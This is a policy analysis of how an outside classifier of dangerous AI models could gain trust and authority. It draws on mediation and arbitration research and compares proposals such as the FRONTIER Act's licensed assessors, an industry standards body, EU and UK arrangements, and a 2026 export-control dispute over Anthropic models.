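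The Pentagon dispute shows how a party's alternatives to an outside classifier can change. At first the Department of War presumably expected to lose little by applying the label itself, so an outside assessor had almost nothing to offer it. An assessor would have been most attractive to the department after Judge Lin suspended the measures and before the appeals court ruled in the department's favour.

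Each side also acts on its own estimate of the tilt. In the original example, a neutral classifier would leave B with a loss of 4, but if B believed that t was 3, it would expect to lose 7 and would refuse. A classifier therefore has to be believed, and research on mediation suggests that being neutral is not enough to achieve this.

### Why a neutral mediator may not be believed

A mediator helps two sides reach an agreement, while an arbitrator decides the matter for them. *Which Side Are You On* (Kydd, 2003) modelled a mediator who can only talk. Two players divide a prize. Player 1 is content with the present division, but player 2 may prefer to fight over it, and player 1 does not know how much a fight would hurt player 2. The mediator has some information about this and advises player 1. Player 1 then makes an offer, and player 2 either accepts it or fights.

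If player 1 hears that player 2 is unlikely to fight, it offers less, which raises the risk of war. A mediator who only wants peace will therefore say that player 2 is ready to fight, whatever the evidence. Player 1 can work this out, so it ignores the mediator.

Kydd's illustrative values show how strong the mediator's temptation to lie is. Player 1 holds 60% of the prize but would have only a 40% chance of winning a war, and the mediator's information is right 60% of the time. Suppose the mediator learns that player 2 is probably unwilling to fight. By Kydd's formulas, if she reports this honestly, player 1 asks to keep 50% of the prize and the chance of war is 20%. If she lies and player 1 believes her, player 1 asks for about 42% and the chance of war falls to about 3%.

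She will tell the truth only if she also cares how much player 1 gets. A weight of 1 means that she values player 1's share as much as player 1 does. If a war would harm her as much as it harms player 1, she is honest when her weight is between about 0.78 and 1.38. If her weight is lower, she hides player 2's weakness to keep the peace, and if it is higher, she favors player 1 so strongly that she urges player 1 to hold firm even when player 2 will probably fight.

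Kydd illustrates this with two wars. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falklands. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin gave the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic a similar warning about a NATO invasion, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milosevic believed the warning because Russia was known to favour Serbia. Two cases cannot establish the theory, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which the threat of invasion mattered little.

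If a classifier's sponsors judge it only by whether the two sides stay calm, its staff have a reason to choose whichever label is least likely to start a quarrel. Both sides will then discount its findings, including the true ones.

Kydd's case for bias applies less well to a classifier. His mediator advises one side privately and cannot prove what it says, whereas a classifier gives both sides the same finding and can often support it with tests that others can repeat. If B's engineers can rerun a test and get the same result, B does not need to trust the tester's motives. Those motives matter again when the evidence has to stay secret. A known bias can then sometimes help, because a finding that goes against it is more convincing. For example, American officials would have good reason to believe an institute known for its suspicion of Chinese models if it declared one of them harmless.

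Kydd adds that good mediators are rare, since those who know the other side well tend to share its outlook. Haig's long association with British officials allowed him to judge British resolve, but it also led the Argentines to discount his advice. A classifier has the same difficulty recruiting staff, because the people who know a laboratory's models best have often worked there.

### Mediators who vouch for each side

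Classification is closer to a second problem, in which each side wants to know whether it can safely trust the other. In *The Honest Broker*, Kydd (2005) considered two players who can each cooperate or defect. Both gain if both cooperate, and neither gains if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates may gain more than from mutual cooperation, at the other's expense. The mediator knows something about each player's past conduct and privately tells the other whether that player is trustworthy.

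In a single encounter, both players can believe the mediator only if she would rather see no deal than see either of them exploit the other. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the mediator gains 1 if both cooperate and loses 1 if B exploits A, and that A will cooperate only if she vouches for B. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that B will cooperate, vouching is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to her, so she warns A. At 80% it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so she vouches. A mediator who does not mind exploitation would expect 0.3 and 0.8 from vouching, so she would vouch for B both times and A would learn nothing from it.

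A mediator who is biased towards B has the same problem when she talks to A about B, although B can believe what she says about A. This seems to contradict Kydd's earlier paper only because the mediator's task is different. In the earlier paper she persuades one side to make a concession, and in the later one she has to reassure both. In both models, a mediator who cares only about avoiding conflict is useless.

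A classifier that labels a system harmless is vouching for it, so the classifier's staff should lose something, such as their posts or reputation, if they wrongly clear either side's system.

Repeated work can supply this incentive. In another version of the model, the players stop hiring a mediator who has vouched for someone who then defects. The wish for future work can keep even a mildly biased mediator honest, though not a strongly biased one. Kydd gives the example of private judges at medieval fairs, who kept records of merchants' past conduct and had a long-term interest in their own reputations. President Clinton, by contrast, had a great deal to gain at Camp David in 2000 from one agreement between Israel and the Palestinians, and little prospect of mediating another like it. A permanent classifier would have incentives more like those of the judges.

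But this arrangement has a weakness that matters more for classifiers than for mediators. A mediator who warns against everyone never vouches for a cheat, so she never loses her job. A classifier penalised only for missed dangers could likewise protect itself by labelling every doubtful system harmful. Its overseers would also have to penalise false positives, which are harder to detect because a system kept off the market has no record of use to show that it was harmless.

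### Third parties without enforcement power

Rival states are unlikely to give an outsider the power to enforce its findings. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, studied how much that power matters. In their model, two sides dispute a prize, and a war would destroy part of it. Each side is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Both report their strength privately to a third party, which then either proposes a division of the prize or walks away, in which case the two sides fight. An arbitrator can impose the division, while a mediator can only recommend it. In this model, the best mediator prevents war exactly as often as the best arbitrator.

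Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the prize and each side has a 60% chance of being strong. A strong side that fights would get 0.7 of the prize against a weak opponent and 0.4 against a strong one. According to the paper's formulas, the arbitrator awards a strong side about 0.63 against a weak one. A mediator cannot recommend that division, because the strong side would realise that its opponent was weak and fight for 0.7. Instead she recommends 0.7 in two-thirds of these cases and an even split in the rest, which averages about 0.63.

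The strong side accepts the even split because the mediator sometimes also recommends it when both sides are strong. A strong side offered half therefore thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its opponent is weak. At those odds, war would bring it 0.5 on average, which is no more than the offer.

The mediator must also sometimes give up, or weak sides would claim to be strong. When both sides say they are strong, she walks away in five cases out of nine and they fight. The overall chance of war is 20% with either the mediator or the arbitrator. If the two sides exchange honest reports directly, the lowest chance they can achieve is 30%. A weak side is more reluctant to admit its weakness to an opponent than to a discreet mediator, so stopping it from bluffing requires a greater risk of war.

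This is encouraging for a classifier without enforcement power, as long as both sides can speak to it in confidence. But the mediator succeeds partly by keeping the strong side uncertain, and a classifier cannot do this by giving harmful and harmless systems the same label. It can withhold other details, for example by publishing "harmless" without revealing how far a developer's models lag behind its rival's.

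Hörner and colleagues warn that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. A classifier could make a similar commitment by announcing in advance that it will issue no finding if a side withholds access. Sponsors who insist on a finding every time would take away this leverage.

The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model knows only what the two sides tell her. Fey and Ramsay found that a mediator who shuttles between the sides in this way has no advantage over direct talks. Hörner and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to what each side is hiding. Fey and Ramsay's players hide what a war would cost them, whereas Hörner and colleagues' players hide their strength, which also affects what the opponent can win. A classifier that runs its own tests can contribute in either situation, because it brings information neither side could credibly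 supply about itself.

### Arbitrators whom both sides can reject

In labour disputes, unions and employers often choose an arbitrator together, and either can reject a candidate it distrusts. If an arbitrator regularly favours one side, the other will reject him next time. The economist Orley Ashenfelter argued in *Arbitrator Behavior* (1987) that this process makes arbitrators' decisions statistically exchangeable, meaning that the pattern of awards does not depend on who makes them. He also argued that the two sides accept arbitration partly because they cannot predict the award. If one side knew it would lose, it would have no reason to take part.

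Marburger (2018), in *Examing arbitrator exchangeability in Major League Baseball*, writes that arbitrators want to be rehired, so they make decisions that blend in with those of their colleagues. The convergence is probably incomplete. Bloom (1986), in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, found that arbitrators tended to split the difference between the two sides' final offers, but that their preferences varied considerably. His results are also consistent with arbitrators paying close attention to the facts of each case.

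This mechanism could discipline a classifier only if there are several competent candidates and enough cases for each side to notice a pattern. Assessors of ordinary deployments might judge enough cases, but there are too few frontier models for their assessors to do the same.

Convergence also does not guarantee accuracy. Arbitrators move towards decisions that keep both clients willing to hire them, and those decisions may all be wrong in the same way. A wage award can fall halfway between two offers, but the question of whether a model can help an amateur make a nerve agent may have no halfway answer. An assessor who wanted to please both sides might still call a serious danger moderate.

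Publishing an assessor's reasons and, later, whether events confirmed each finding would be safer than publishing only a count of findings for and against each side. A bare count could be harmful, because an assessor who had correctly found against a developer three times might clear its fourth model just to balance the record. In *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy* (2013), Klement and Neeman modelled how such information affects both the choice of arbitrators and their incentive to be impartial.

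### Procedures for choosing the members

The simplest selection rule is a mutual veto, under which a candidate serves only if neither side objects. This keeps out anyone one side finds unacceptable, but a side that wants no classifier can veto everyone. A side whose position has improved, like B in the earlier example, can also keep vetoing candidates until it gets one who favours it.

Arbitration agencies therefore often limit the number of vetoes. In the strike-and-rank procedure, also called veto-rank, each side receives the same list with an odd number of names. With five names, each side strikes two and ranks the other three, without seeing the other's choices. At least one name always survives, and the surviving candidate with the best combined rank gets the job. This prevents deadlock if both sides have already agreed to accept someone from the list.

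The procedure works well if both sides answer honestly, but they often have a reason not to. Suppose one side ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, e and the other ranks them b, a, c, d, e. If both are honest, they strike d and e, and a lottery decides between a and b. The first side can secure a by striking b instead of d, and the second can secure b by striking a instead of d. If both try this, they eliminate a and b and end up with c, whom both rank third.

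De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, proved that no procedure with simultaneous choices can always avoid such results when people act strategically. They proposed shortlisting instead, in which one side picks three of the five names and the other chooses the arbitrator from those three. A coin toss can decide who goes first. In theory, shortlisting is the only two-step procedure that always produces a good choice, meaning that no other candidate would suit both sides better and neither side ranks the winner below the middle of its list.

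In the experiment, 70 New York University students used strike-and-rank and 88 used shortlisting. Five letters stood in for the candidates. A student earned $1.00 if the pair chose that student's favourite, $0.75 for the second choice, and so on down to nothing for the last. Each student played 40 rounds, with a new, randomly chosen partner each time. The students knew both sides' preferences, which changed every ten rounds. The table gives the share of pairs that made a poor choice.

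| Preferences of the two sides | Strike-and-rank | Shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only over the top two candidates | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed over the top three, with the same second choice | 12% | 11% |
| Partly opposed, with one side's last choice the other's favourite | 21% | 10% |

Under strike-and-rank, the share of students who answered honestly ranged from 50% in the first pattern to 26% in the last. Experience did not reduce poor choices. In the last pattern, they were more common when students met it late in the session (24%) than early (19%). With shortlisting, they fell from 16% early in the session to 6% late.

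Shortlisting did significantly better in every pattern except the third, where resentment seems to have made it less effective. In that pattern, both sides ranked the same candidate second, which made that candidate an obvious compromise. Some students left the compromise off the shortlist and offered their own favourite with two candidates that both sides disliked. Most partners gave in and chose the favourite, but some deliberately chose one of the bad candidates, even though this left them worse off too. The second pattern had no such compromise, and students rarely retaliated. In the third, 42% of the students who went first put the compromise on the list, perhaps because they expected retaliation.

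There are signs of similar behaviour outside the laboratory. De Clippel and colleagues examined public-sector disputes in New Jersey, where the agency used strike-and-rank between 1985 and 1996. They found 249 instances in which an employer had considered the same two arbitrators in two cases without any new experience of either. The employer reversed its ranking of the two in about a third of these instances. This suggests that employers ranked strategically, although the cases may have called for different skills.

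Results from students playing for a dollar are weak evidence of how governments would behave, and rival governments will not know each other's preferences so precisely. Retaliation could be worse between governments, since officials may also want to look tough at home. The experiment started with a fixed list of names, but two states that distrust each other would first have to agree on who writes the list, and whoever writes it can decide much of the outcome.

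Party appointment avoids the need for a common list. Each side names one member of a three-person panel, and those two choose a neutral chair. Many commentators suspect that appointed members favour the side that chose them. Any such bias is hard to measure from past decisions because parties do not choose their arbitrators at random, as Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev point out in the abstract reproduced in Disputing's *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*. If both appointees always vote for their own side, the chair decides every case, and any bias the chair has determines the panel's bias.

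Even so, the appointees can be useful, because Kydd's work suggests that a side is more likely to accept bad news from someone who shares its interests. If B's own appointee has seen the secret evidence and agrees that B's system is harmful, B's government has a better reason to believe the finding than if it came from the chair alone. But the appointee must not be too partisan, because nobody will be persuaded by a finding in B's favour from a member who would always side with B.

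### The timing of consent

Agreement is easier before either side knows whom the rule will hurt. In the model by Hörner and colleagues, a party that commits to arbitration in advance only needs to expect a good enough result on average, while a party that can refuse each settlement as it arrives has to find every one acceptable. With the numbers used above, a strong side that hasn't yet learned its opponent's strength expects 0.52 from either arbitration or war, so it is just willing to take part. Once it learns that the opponent is weak, it would get 0.7 from war and only 0.63 from the award, so it wants to leave.

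A side can have reason to accept a neutral classifier and then to leave after an adverse finding. Suppose B would lose 6 without a classifier. With one, it has an even chance of losing 1 after a favourable finding or 7 after an adverse one. Its expected loss is 4, so it joins. If the finding is adverse, B loses 7 by complying but 6 by returning to its old position. It will stay only if leaving would add at least 1 to its loss, for example because it would lose access to the other side's market or the right to inspect the other side's systems.

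The best time to agree on a classifier is before any developer or state has a system that would obviously fail its tests. A government that already has a secret project above the proposed limit knows that the rule will restrict it first, so it won't be reassured that the rule would be good for it on average across possible cases. But parties that agree early know less about the technology and may write a definition that soon goes out of date. They can reduce this problem by fixing the selection procedure and the amendment rules early, and revising the technical tests on set dates.

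A change in relative power is harder to plan for. In the first example, B accepted a neutral body when its alternative was a loss of 6 and rejected the same body when its alternative improved to 3, possibly without any complaint about the body's findings. A side benefit worth between 1 and 6 would have kept both sides in the arrangement throughout, so it may be worth giving a rising power more at the start than its position then requires.

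Exit rules also matter, because a side that can leave at a day's notice can wait until investigators are close to an adverse finding and then withdraw. A notice period longer than a normal investigation, with a duty to finish open cases, would formally prevent this. A sovereign state can still refuse to cooperate, and states have rejected outside classifiers after adverse findings.

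## Where the classifier's authority comes from

A state or company that dislikes a finding will ask why it should obey. A classifier's authority can come from four sources:

- A statute can give it power over everyone within a country's reach, including those who never agreed to the arrangement.
- A licence lets a private body do official work until the government takes the licence away.
- A contract or membership agreement binds whoever signs it, usually only for as long as they stay.
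- Control of market access gives it power over anyone who wants to sell, because a developer that fails the test loses customers.

One body can draw on several of these sources of authority. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its rules bind brokers because they are members, but federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and a broker whom FINRA expels can no longer do that business.

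Authority also varies in strength. Some classifiers can only advise, publishing findings that everyone else is free to ignore. Others can refer a case to an official, who must consider it. The strongest can decide, and their label takes effect unless a higher authority overturns it. Legal standing and strength do not always go together, since a legislature can create a panel that only advises.

The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a test case for the proposed designs. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that it was an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind such letters, exempts them from most of the court review that other agency decisions face. Under a design that lets the government keep the power to issue these letters, a classifier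 could have prevented the directive only by persuading the department not to act, or with the help of another law that barred the department from using its export powers this way.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license assessors

Under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July 2026, the classifier's authority would come from statute and licence. The bill calls its private assessors independent verification organizations (IVOs) and leaves the decision to stop a model to the Secretary of Commerce.

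The US House bill text classifies developers by their revenue and spending on AI development. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, and it must also retain an IVO. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies are in this top tier.

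An auditor checks whether the company kept its own promises, while an IVO judges whether the promises and safeguards are good enough. A smaller laboratory with a dangerous model would have an auditor at most, although the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it.

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and metrics, how it would prescribe fixes and keep up with the technology, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. This is a demanding standard for a young field. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it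 is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO that submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence from the industry, neglected its duties or failed to keep up with the technology. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it can show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

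This gives IVOs a reason not to vouch for dangerous models, and Kydd's work suggests that a trustworthy third party needs such a reason. But the bill has no matching penalty for false alarms, so an IVO can repeatedly call harmless models dangerous and keep its licence as long as it follows its approved plan. The bill also gives IVOs immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, so the licence is the main thing an IVO could lose.

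The bill would give Commerce 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing developers a year from the first suitable licence to retain an IVO. If it became law on 1 January 2027 and Commerce issued the first such licence on the day its rules were due, an existing developer could wait until the end of June 2028 to retain one.

### From an IVO's report to a referral

The developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer can set reasonable security rules, but the IVO must describe in its report any serious limits on its access.

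The IVO reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the wording before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the IVO has seven more days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the report. If the IVO later concludes that new information undermines a clean report, it must submit a correction within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

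If an IVO concludes that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The IVO's opinion has little force in less urgent cases. A developer pays up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report, but the bill lists no penalty for declining to make a recommended fix.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, praised the bill but identified this gap. It asked for tools to make companies correct weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Without such tools, the government's choices are mostly publicity or a shutdown, and officials may hesitate to order a shutdown over a moderate danger.

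### Emergency orders and review

Under the bill, the Secretary can suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order can cover the model's development, release or internal use, and can apply to everyone or only to certain groups. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, but needs neither the Under Secretary's agreement nor a referral from an IVO. The Secretary may therefore decline to act on a danger that an IVO reports, or may stop a developer that has a clean IVO report.

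The process begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing that the danger is too imminent to wait. The order must name the model, describe the source of the risk, and state its preliminary basis and the conditions for lifting it. It lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue a second one on the same facts.

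The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must then share all the information behind the order, show that "adequate evidence" supports it, and rule within 30 days of the request. But the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, conducts the hearing. As in the Pentagon case, the official who imposed the restriction would also hear the first appeal against it.

To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding of facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. A Secretary who has published none can skip the assessment, which gives the Secretary less reason to set a standard. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding.

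Ordinary court review is available only after a final order, first in the federal district court in Washington and then in the D.C. Circuit. The judges ask whether the order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Before then, a court can hear only a claim that the emergency section, or the Secretary's position under the Act, violates the Constitution. A complaint that a particular order was retaliation, like the one Anthropic won before Judge Lin, does not clearly fit this exception, so a company in the same position might have to wait up to 45 days before a judge could hear its complaint.

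In the meantime, disobeying an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one would face up to ten years in prison.

### Whether the Act would have stopped the June directive

Rep. Trahan's office describes the bill's emergency section as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit applies to the President, and no other law authorises such a restriction unless it expressly refers to the section. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

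However, the clause applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the government's reason for acting. The government did not disclose the June order publicly, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes, so Commerce could have told a court that it was controlling foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It could also have said that the danger was serious but fell short of the bill's casualty and damage figures. The clause would thus leave officials freer to use export controls against a small danger than against a large one.

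The bill's loose definition of imminence helps developers here, because the more risks count as imminent, the more restrictions have to go through the emergency procedure. But the clause protects only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer. If Fable 5 was one of those, the clause would not have covered it.

Suppose that it did, and that Lutnick had issued an emergency order on 12 June instead of a letter. He could have issued it without notice, limited it to foreign nationals and kept it in force until 27 July, with no court reviewing the evidence. The actual controls ended on 30 June. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 13 June, the ruling could have come as late as 13 July. A request to lift the order would have brought an answer by 27 June. The Act could therefore have allowed the same 18-day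 shutdown.

The shutdown might still have been shorter. Anthropic would have known on the first evening what had caused the order and what would end it, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. An IVO that already knew the model could have run the Amazon researchers' examples on weaker models, instead of leaving that comparison to Anthropic. The Act probably wouldn't have prevented the order, but it would probably have improved the argument over Fable 5 that followed.

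### The bill's position in December 2026

The bill began with three sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said a combined AI bill could be eligible for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

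Instead, Trahan released an outline of a different version on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that this version would expand independent verification, create an Office of AI Security within Commerce and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The last power would fill much of the gap Fathom identified, because a finding could then lead to a milder response than a shutdown. This version would also leave stricter state laws in force. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

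*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, so Trahan's version has better prospects than the original. Even so, speakers at a Washington event on 1 December doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). One of them, the technology lobbyist Matt Schruers, said that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure.

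### Bodies that the industry would set up

A classifier can gain authority faster through membership than through legislation. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modeled on FINRA. The AI companies would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. He told Axios he wanted it working within months, ideally "before year-end" (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)).

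At first, companies would voluntarily share new models with the body up to 30 days before release. Hassabis wrote in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE that once the body's tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition for deployment in the United States. The body's authority would then come from control over market access as well as from membership, and it would decide whether models could be deployed rather than only advise. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

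The 30-day review would probably not have changed events in June. Fable 5 had already gone through long outside testing, and the Amazon researchers found their workaround only after the launch. Under a more relevant part of the plan, companies would work with the body on critical weaknesses that emerge after release. Amazon could have sent its report there first, and specialists could have told Commerce how serious the workaround was. But Commerce would have been free to disregard them, because an agreement among companies cannot remove a government's powers.

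American constitutional law also limits how much a private body can decide by itself. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, could review the expulsion. An AI body with power over market access would probably need similar government oversight. It could then be credibly independent in a dispute between two companies, but less so in one involving the government that oversaw it.

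In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took up the idea of a joint body with their plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The founders could quickly bind themselves to its decisions, but a rival that stayed out would have no obligation to follow them unless customers or the government began to require the authority's approval.

The same month, the heads of the leading AI companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that it relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Unlike an agreement among companies alone, this one at least included the government. A signed promise by Commerce to seek an outside assessment before restricting a model would have been useful in June, even without legal force, because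 Commerce would have had to explain breaking it. But a voluntary accord gives a developer little protection once officials believe an attack is close.

### Agencies and courts with the power to block

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants government to make the decision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration. Under the plan, a federal agency could block model releases from the agency's first day, whereas the body Hassabis proposes would start with voluntary reviews. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined legislation that would add outside testing and place evaluators inside the laboratories.

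A permanent agency would bring technical staff with a clear duty to judge the evidence and a procedure known in advance, both of which were missing in June. But it would not be a third party in a dispute with the government, and its verdict would not stop another department from using a different law. To prevent the June directive, the agency's statute would have needed an exclusivity clause with broader wording than the one in the FRONTIER Act.

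On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would give judges the deciding role. Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

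The court requirement puts the decision further from both the developer and the department that wants to act than any of the other designs. Commerce could not have shut off Fable 5 by letter on a Friday evening if the requirement also covered export controls, but the June directive could have gone ahead unchanged if it covered only the new blocking power. The advocates' objection still has merit, because a court needs evidence before it can act, and unlicensed evaluators whom the developer is free to choose may not supply any that hurts the developer. Judges would also have to decide a technical question very quickly, perhaps with secret evidence from only one side.

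Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would make government review mandatory. This would help with developers who refuse tests, but Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before the launch. After a formal review, officials could still have reversed themselves, though they might have been slower to do it because they would have had to explain what the review had missed.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give a second department the power to shut down AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), operators would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security. After consulting Commerce and the intelligence agencies, the department could order an operator to slow down or switch off its system. Operators that defied an emergency order would face penalties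 of up to $20 million a day. Congress would need to reconcile the bill with the FRONTIER Act, whose exclusivity clause overrides any other shutdown power that does not mention it. Otherwise, a developer that received an order from one department could argue that only the other had the authority to issue it.

### State, European and British arrangements

American states have moved faster than Congress. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with its frontier-AI safeguards, starting in 2028. California requires the larger developers to publish their risk frameworks and report incidents. New York has similar rules and is creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

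An Illinois audit could give both sides in a federal dispute facts that neither had produced. But Commerce would learn little about a newly discovered jailbreak from a yearly compliance check, and a state cannot overrule a federal export control. Congress can also remove the audits. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting obligations on developers, while Trahan's outline would displace only the weaker state laws.

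The European Union's AI Act sets up a scientific panel of experts. The European Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of AI providers. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office, with its facts and reasons. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and eventually tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The panel has about as much power as an American IVO, because it can report a danger but the Commission decides how to respond.

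One advantage the panel has in a dispute like the one in June is that it does not answer to the US government. Whether it had judged Fable 5 safe or unsafe, its view would have been hard to dismiss as a favour to the Commerce Department or to an American company. But that view would have had no legal effect on an American export control, even though the control cut off European users.

The British government founded UK AISI in 2023 without statutory powers to demand access or block a release, and the institute has relied on developers' cooperation. That cooperation was enough for it to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But Commerce had no duty to ask the institute's opinion before the shutdown, and Anthropic had no right to insist that Commerce do so.

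The table shows how the main designs divide the work.

| Design | Who defines the harm | Who tests | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Congress, with detailed rules from Commerce | A licensed IVO | The Secretary of Commerce | Federal courts, once the order is final |
| Hassabis's body | The body, under federal oversight | The body | The developer at first; the body if passing becomes compulsory | The federal agency above it |
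| Amodei's agency | Congress and the agency | Outside evaluators | The agency | Federal courts |
| Anthropic's circulated bill | Congress | Unlicensed evaluators | A court, at the government's request | Higher courts |
| Illinois audits | State law | An independent auditor | Nobody, as regards release | Congress, by displacing state law |
| EU AI Act | EU law and the Commission | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission | The EU's Court of Justice |
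| UK AISI | The institute | The institute | The developer | Nobody, since its findings do not bind |

### Making the government answer a finding

None of the American designs requires the government to get an outside body's agreement before it restricts a model. This is reasonable because officials may hold secret intelligence that an assessor has not seen, voters can remove a government but not an IVO, and a private veto over national security would face the same constitutional objection as FINRA's expulsions.

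Congress could still make an assessor's finding harder to ignore. It could let Commerce act at once under any law, including export controls, but require it to send the evidence to a qualified assessor within a day. The restriction would lapse after, say, ten days unless the assessor confirmed the facts or the Secretary published reasons for disagreeing. The Secretary would keep the final decision, and a court reviewing it later could compare the Secretary's reasons with a neutral account of the facts.

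Such a rule would not have prevented the June directive either, since Commerce could still have sent its letter that Friday evening. But by 22 June the department would have had to produce a confirmed finding, publicly contradict one or let the models return. The rule would have to apply to every restriction on an assessed model, regardless of the restriction's legal ground or how much computing power went into the model. Otherwise, officials could avoid the assessor by choosing a different law or describing the danger differently.

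## How the classifier gets evidence without exposing secrets

An assessor who has ten days to confirm the facts behind a restriction needs evidence that the developer and the government would rather keep secret. The developer has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and training records, and may know of jailbreaks it has not yet fixed. The government may have intelligence about who is trying to misuse the model.

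Seeing more of the evidence lets an assessor rely less on the parties' word, but it also makes the assessor a bigger target for spies and a possible source of leaks. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards. An assessor who works for several developers might accidentally pass one company's methods to another, and an inspector who understands a rival state's laboratory well enough to judge it could also help their own government copy it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that thieves have already taken research from at least two frontier developers.

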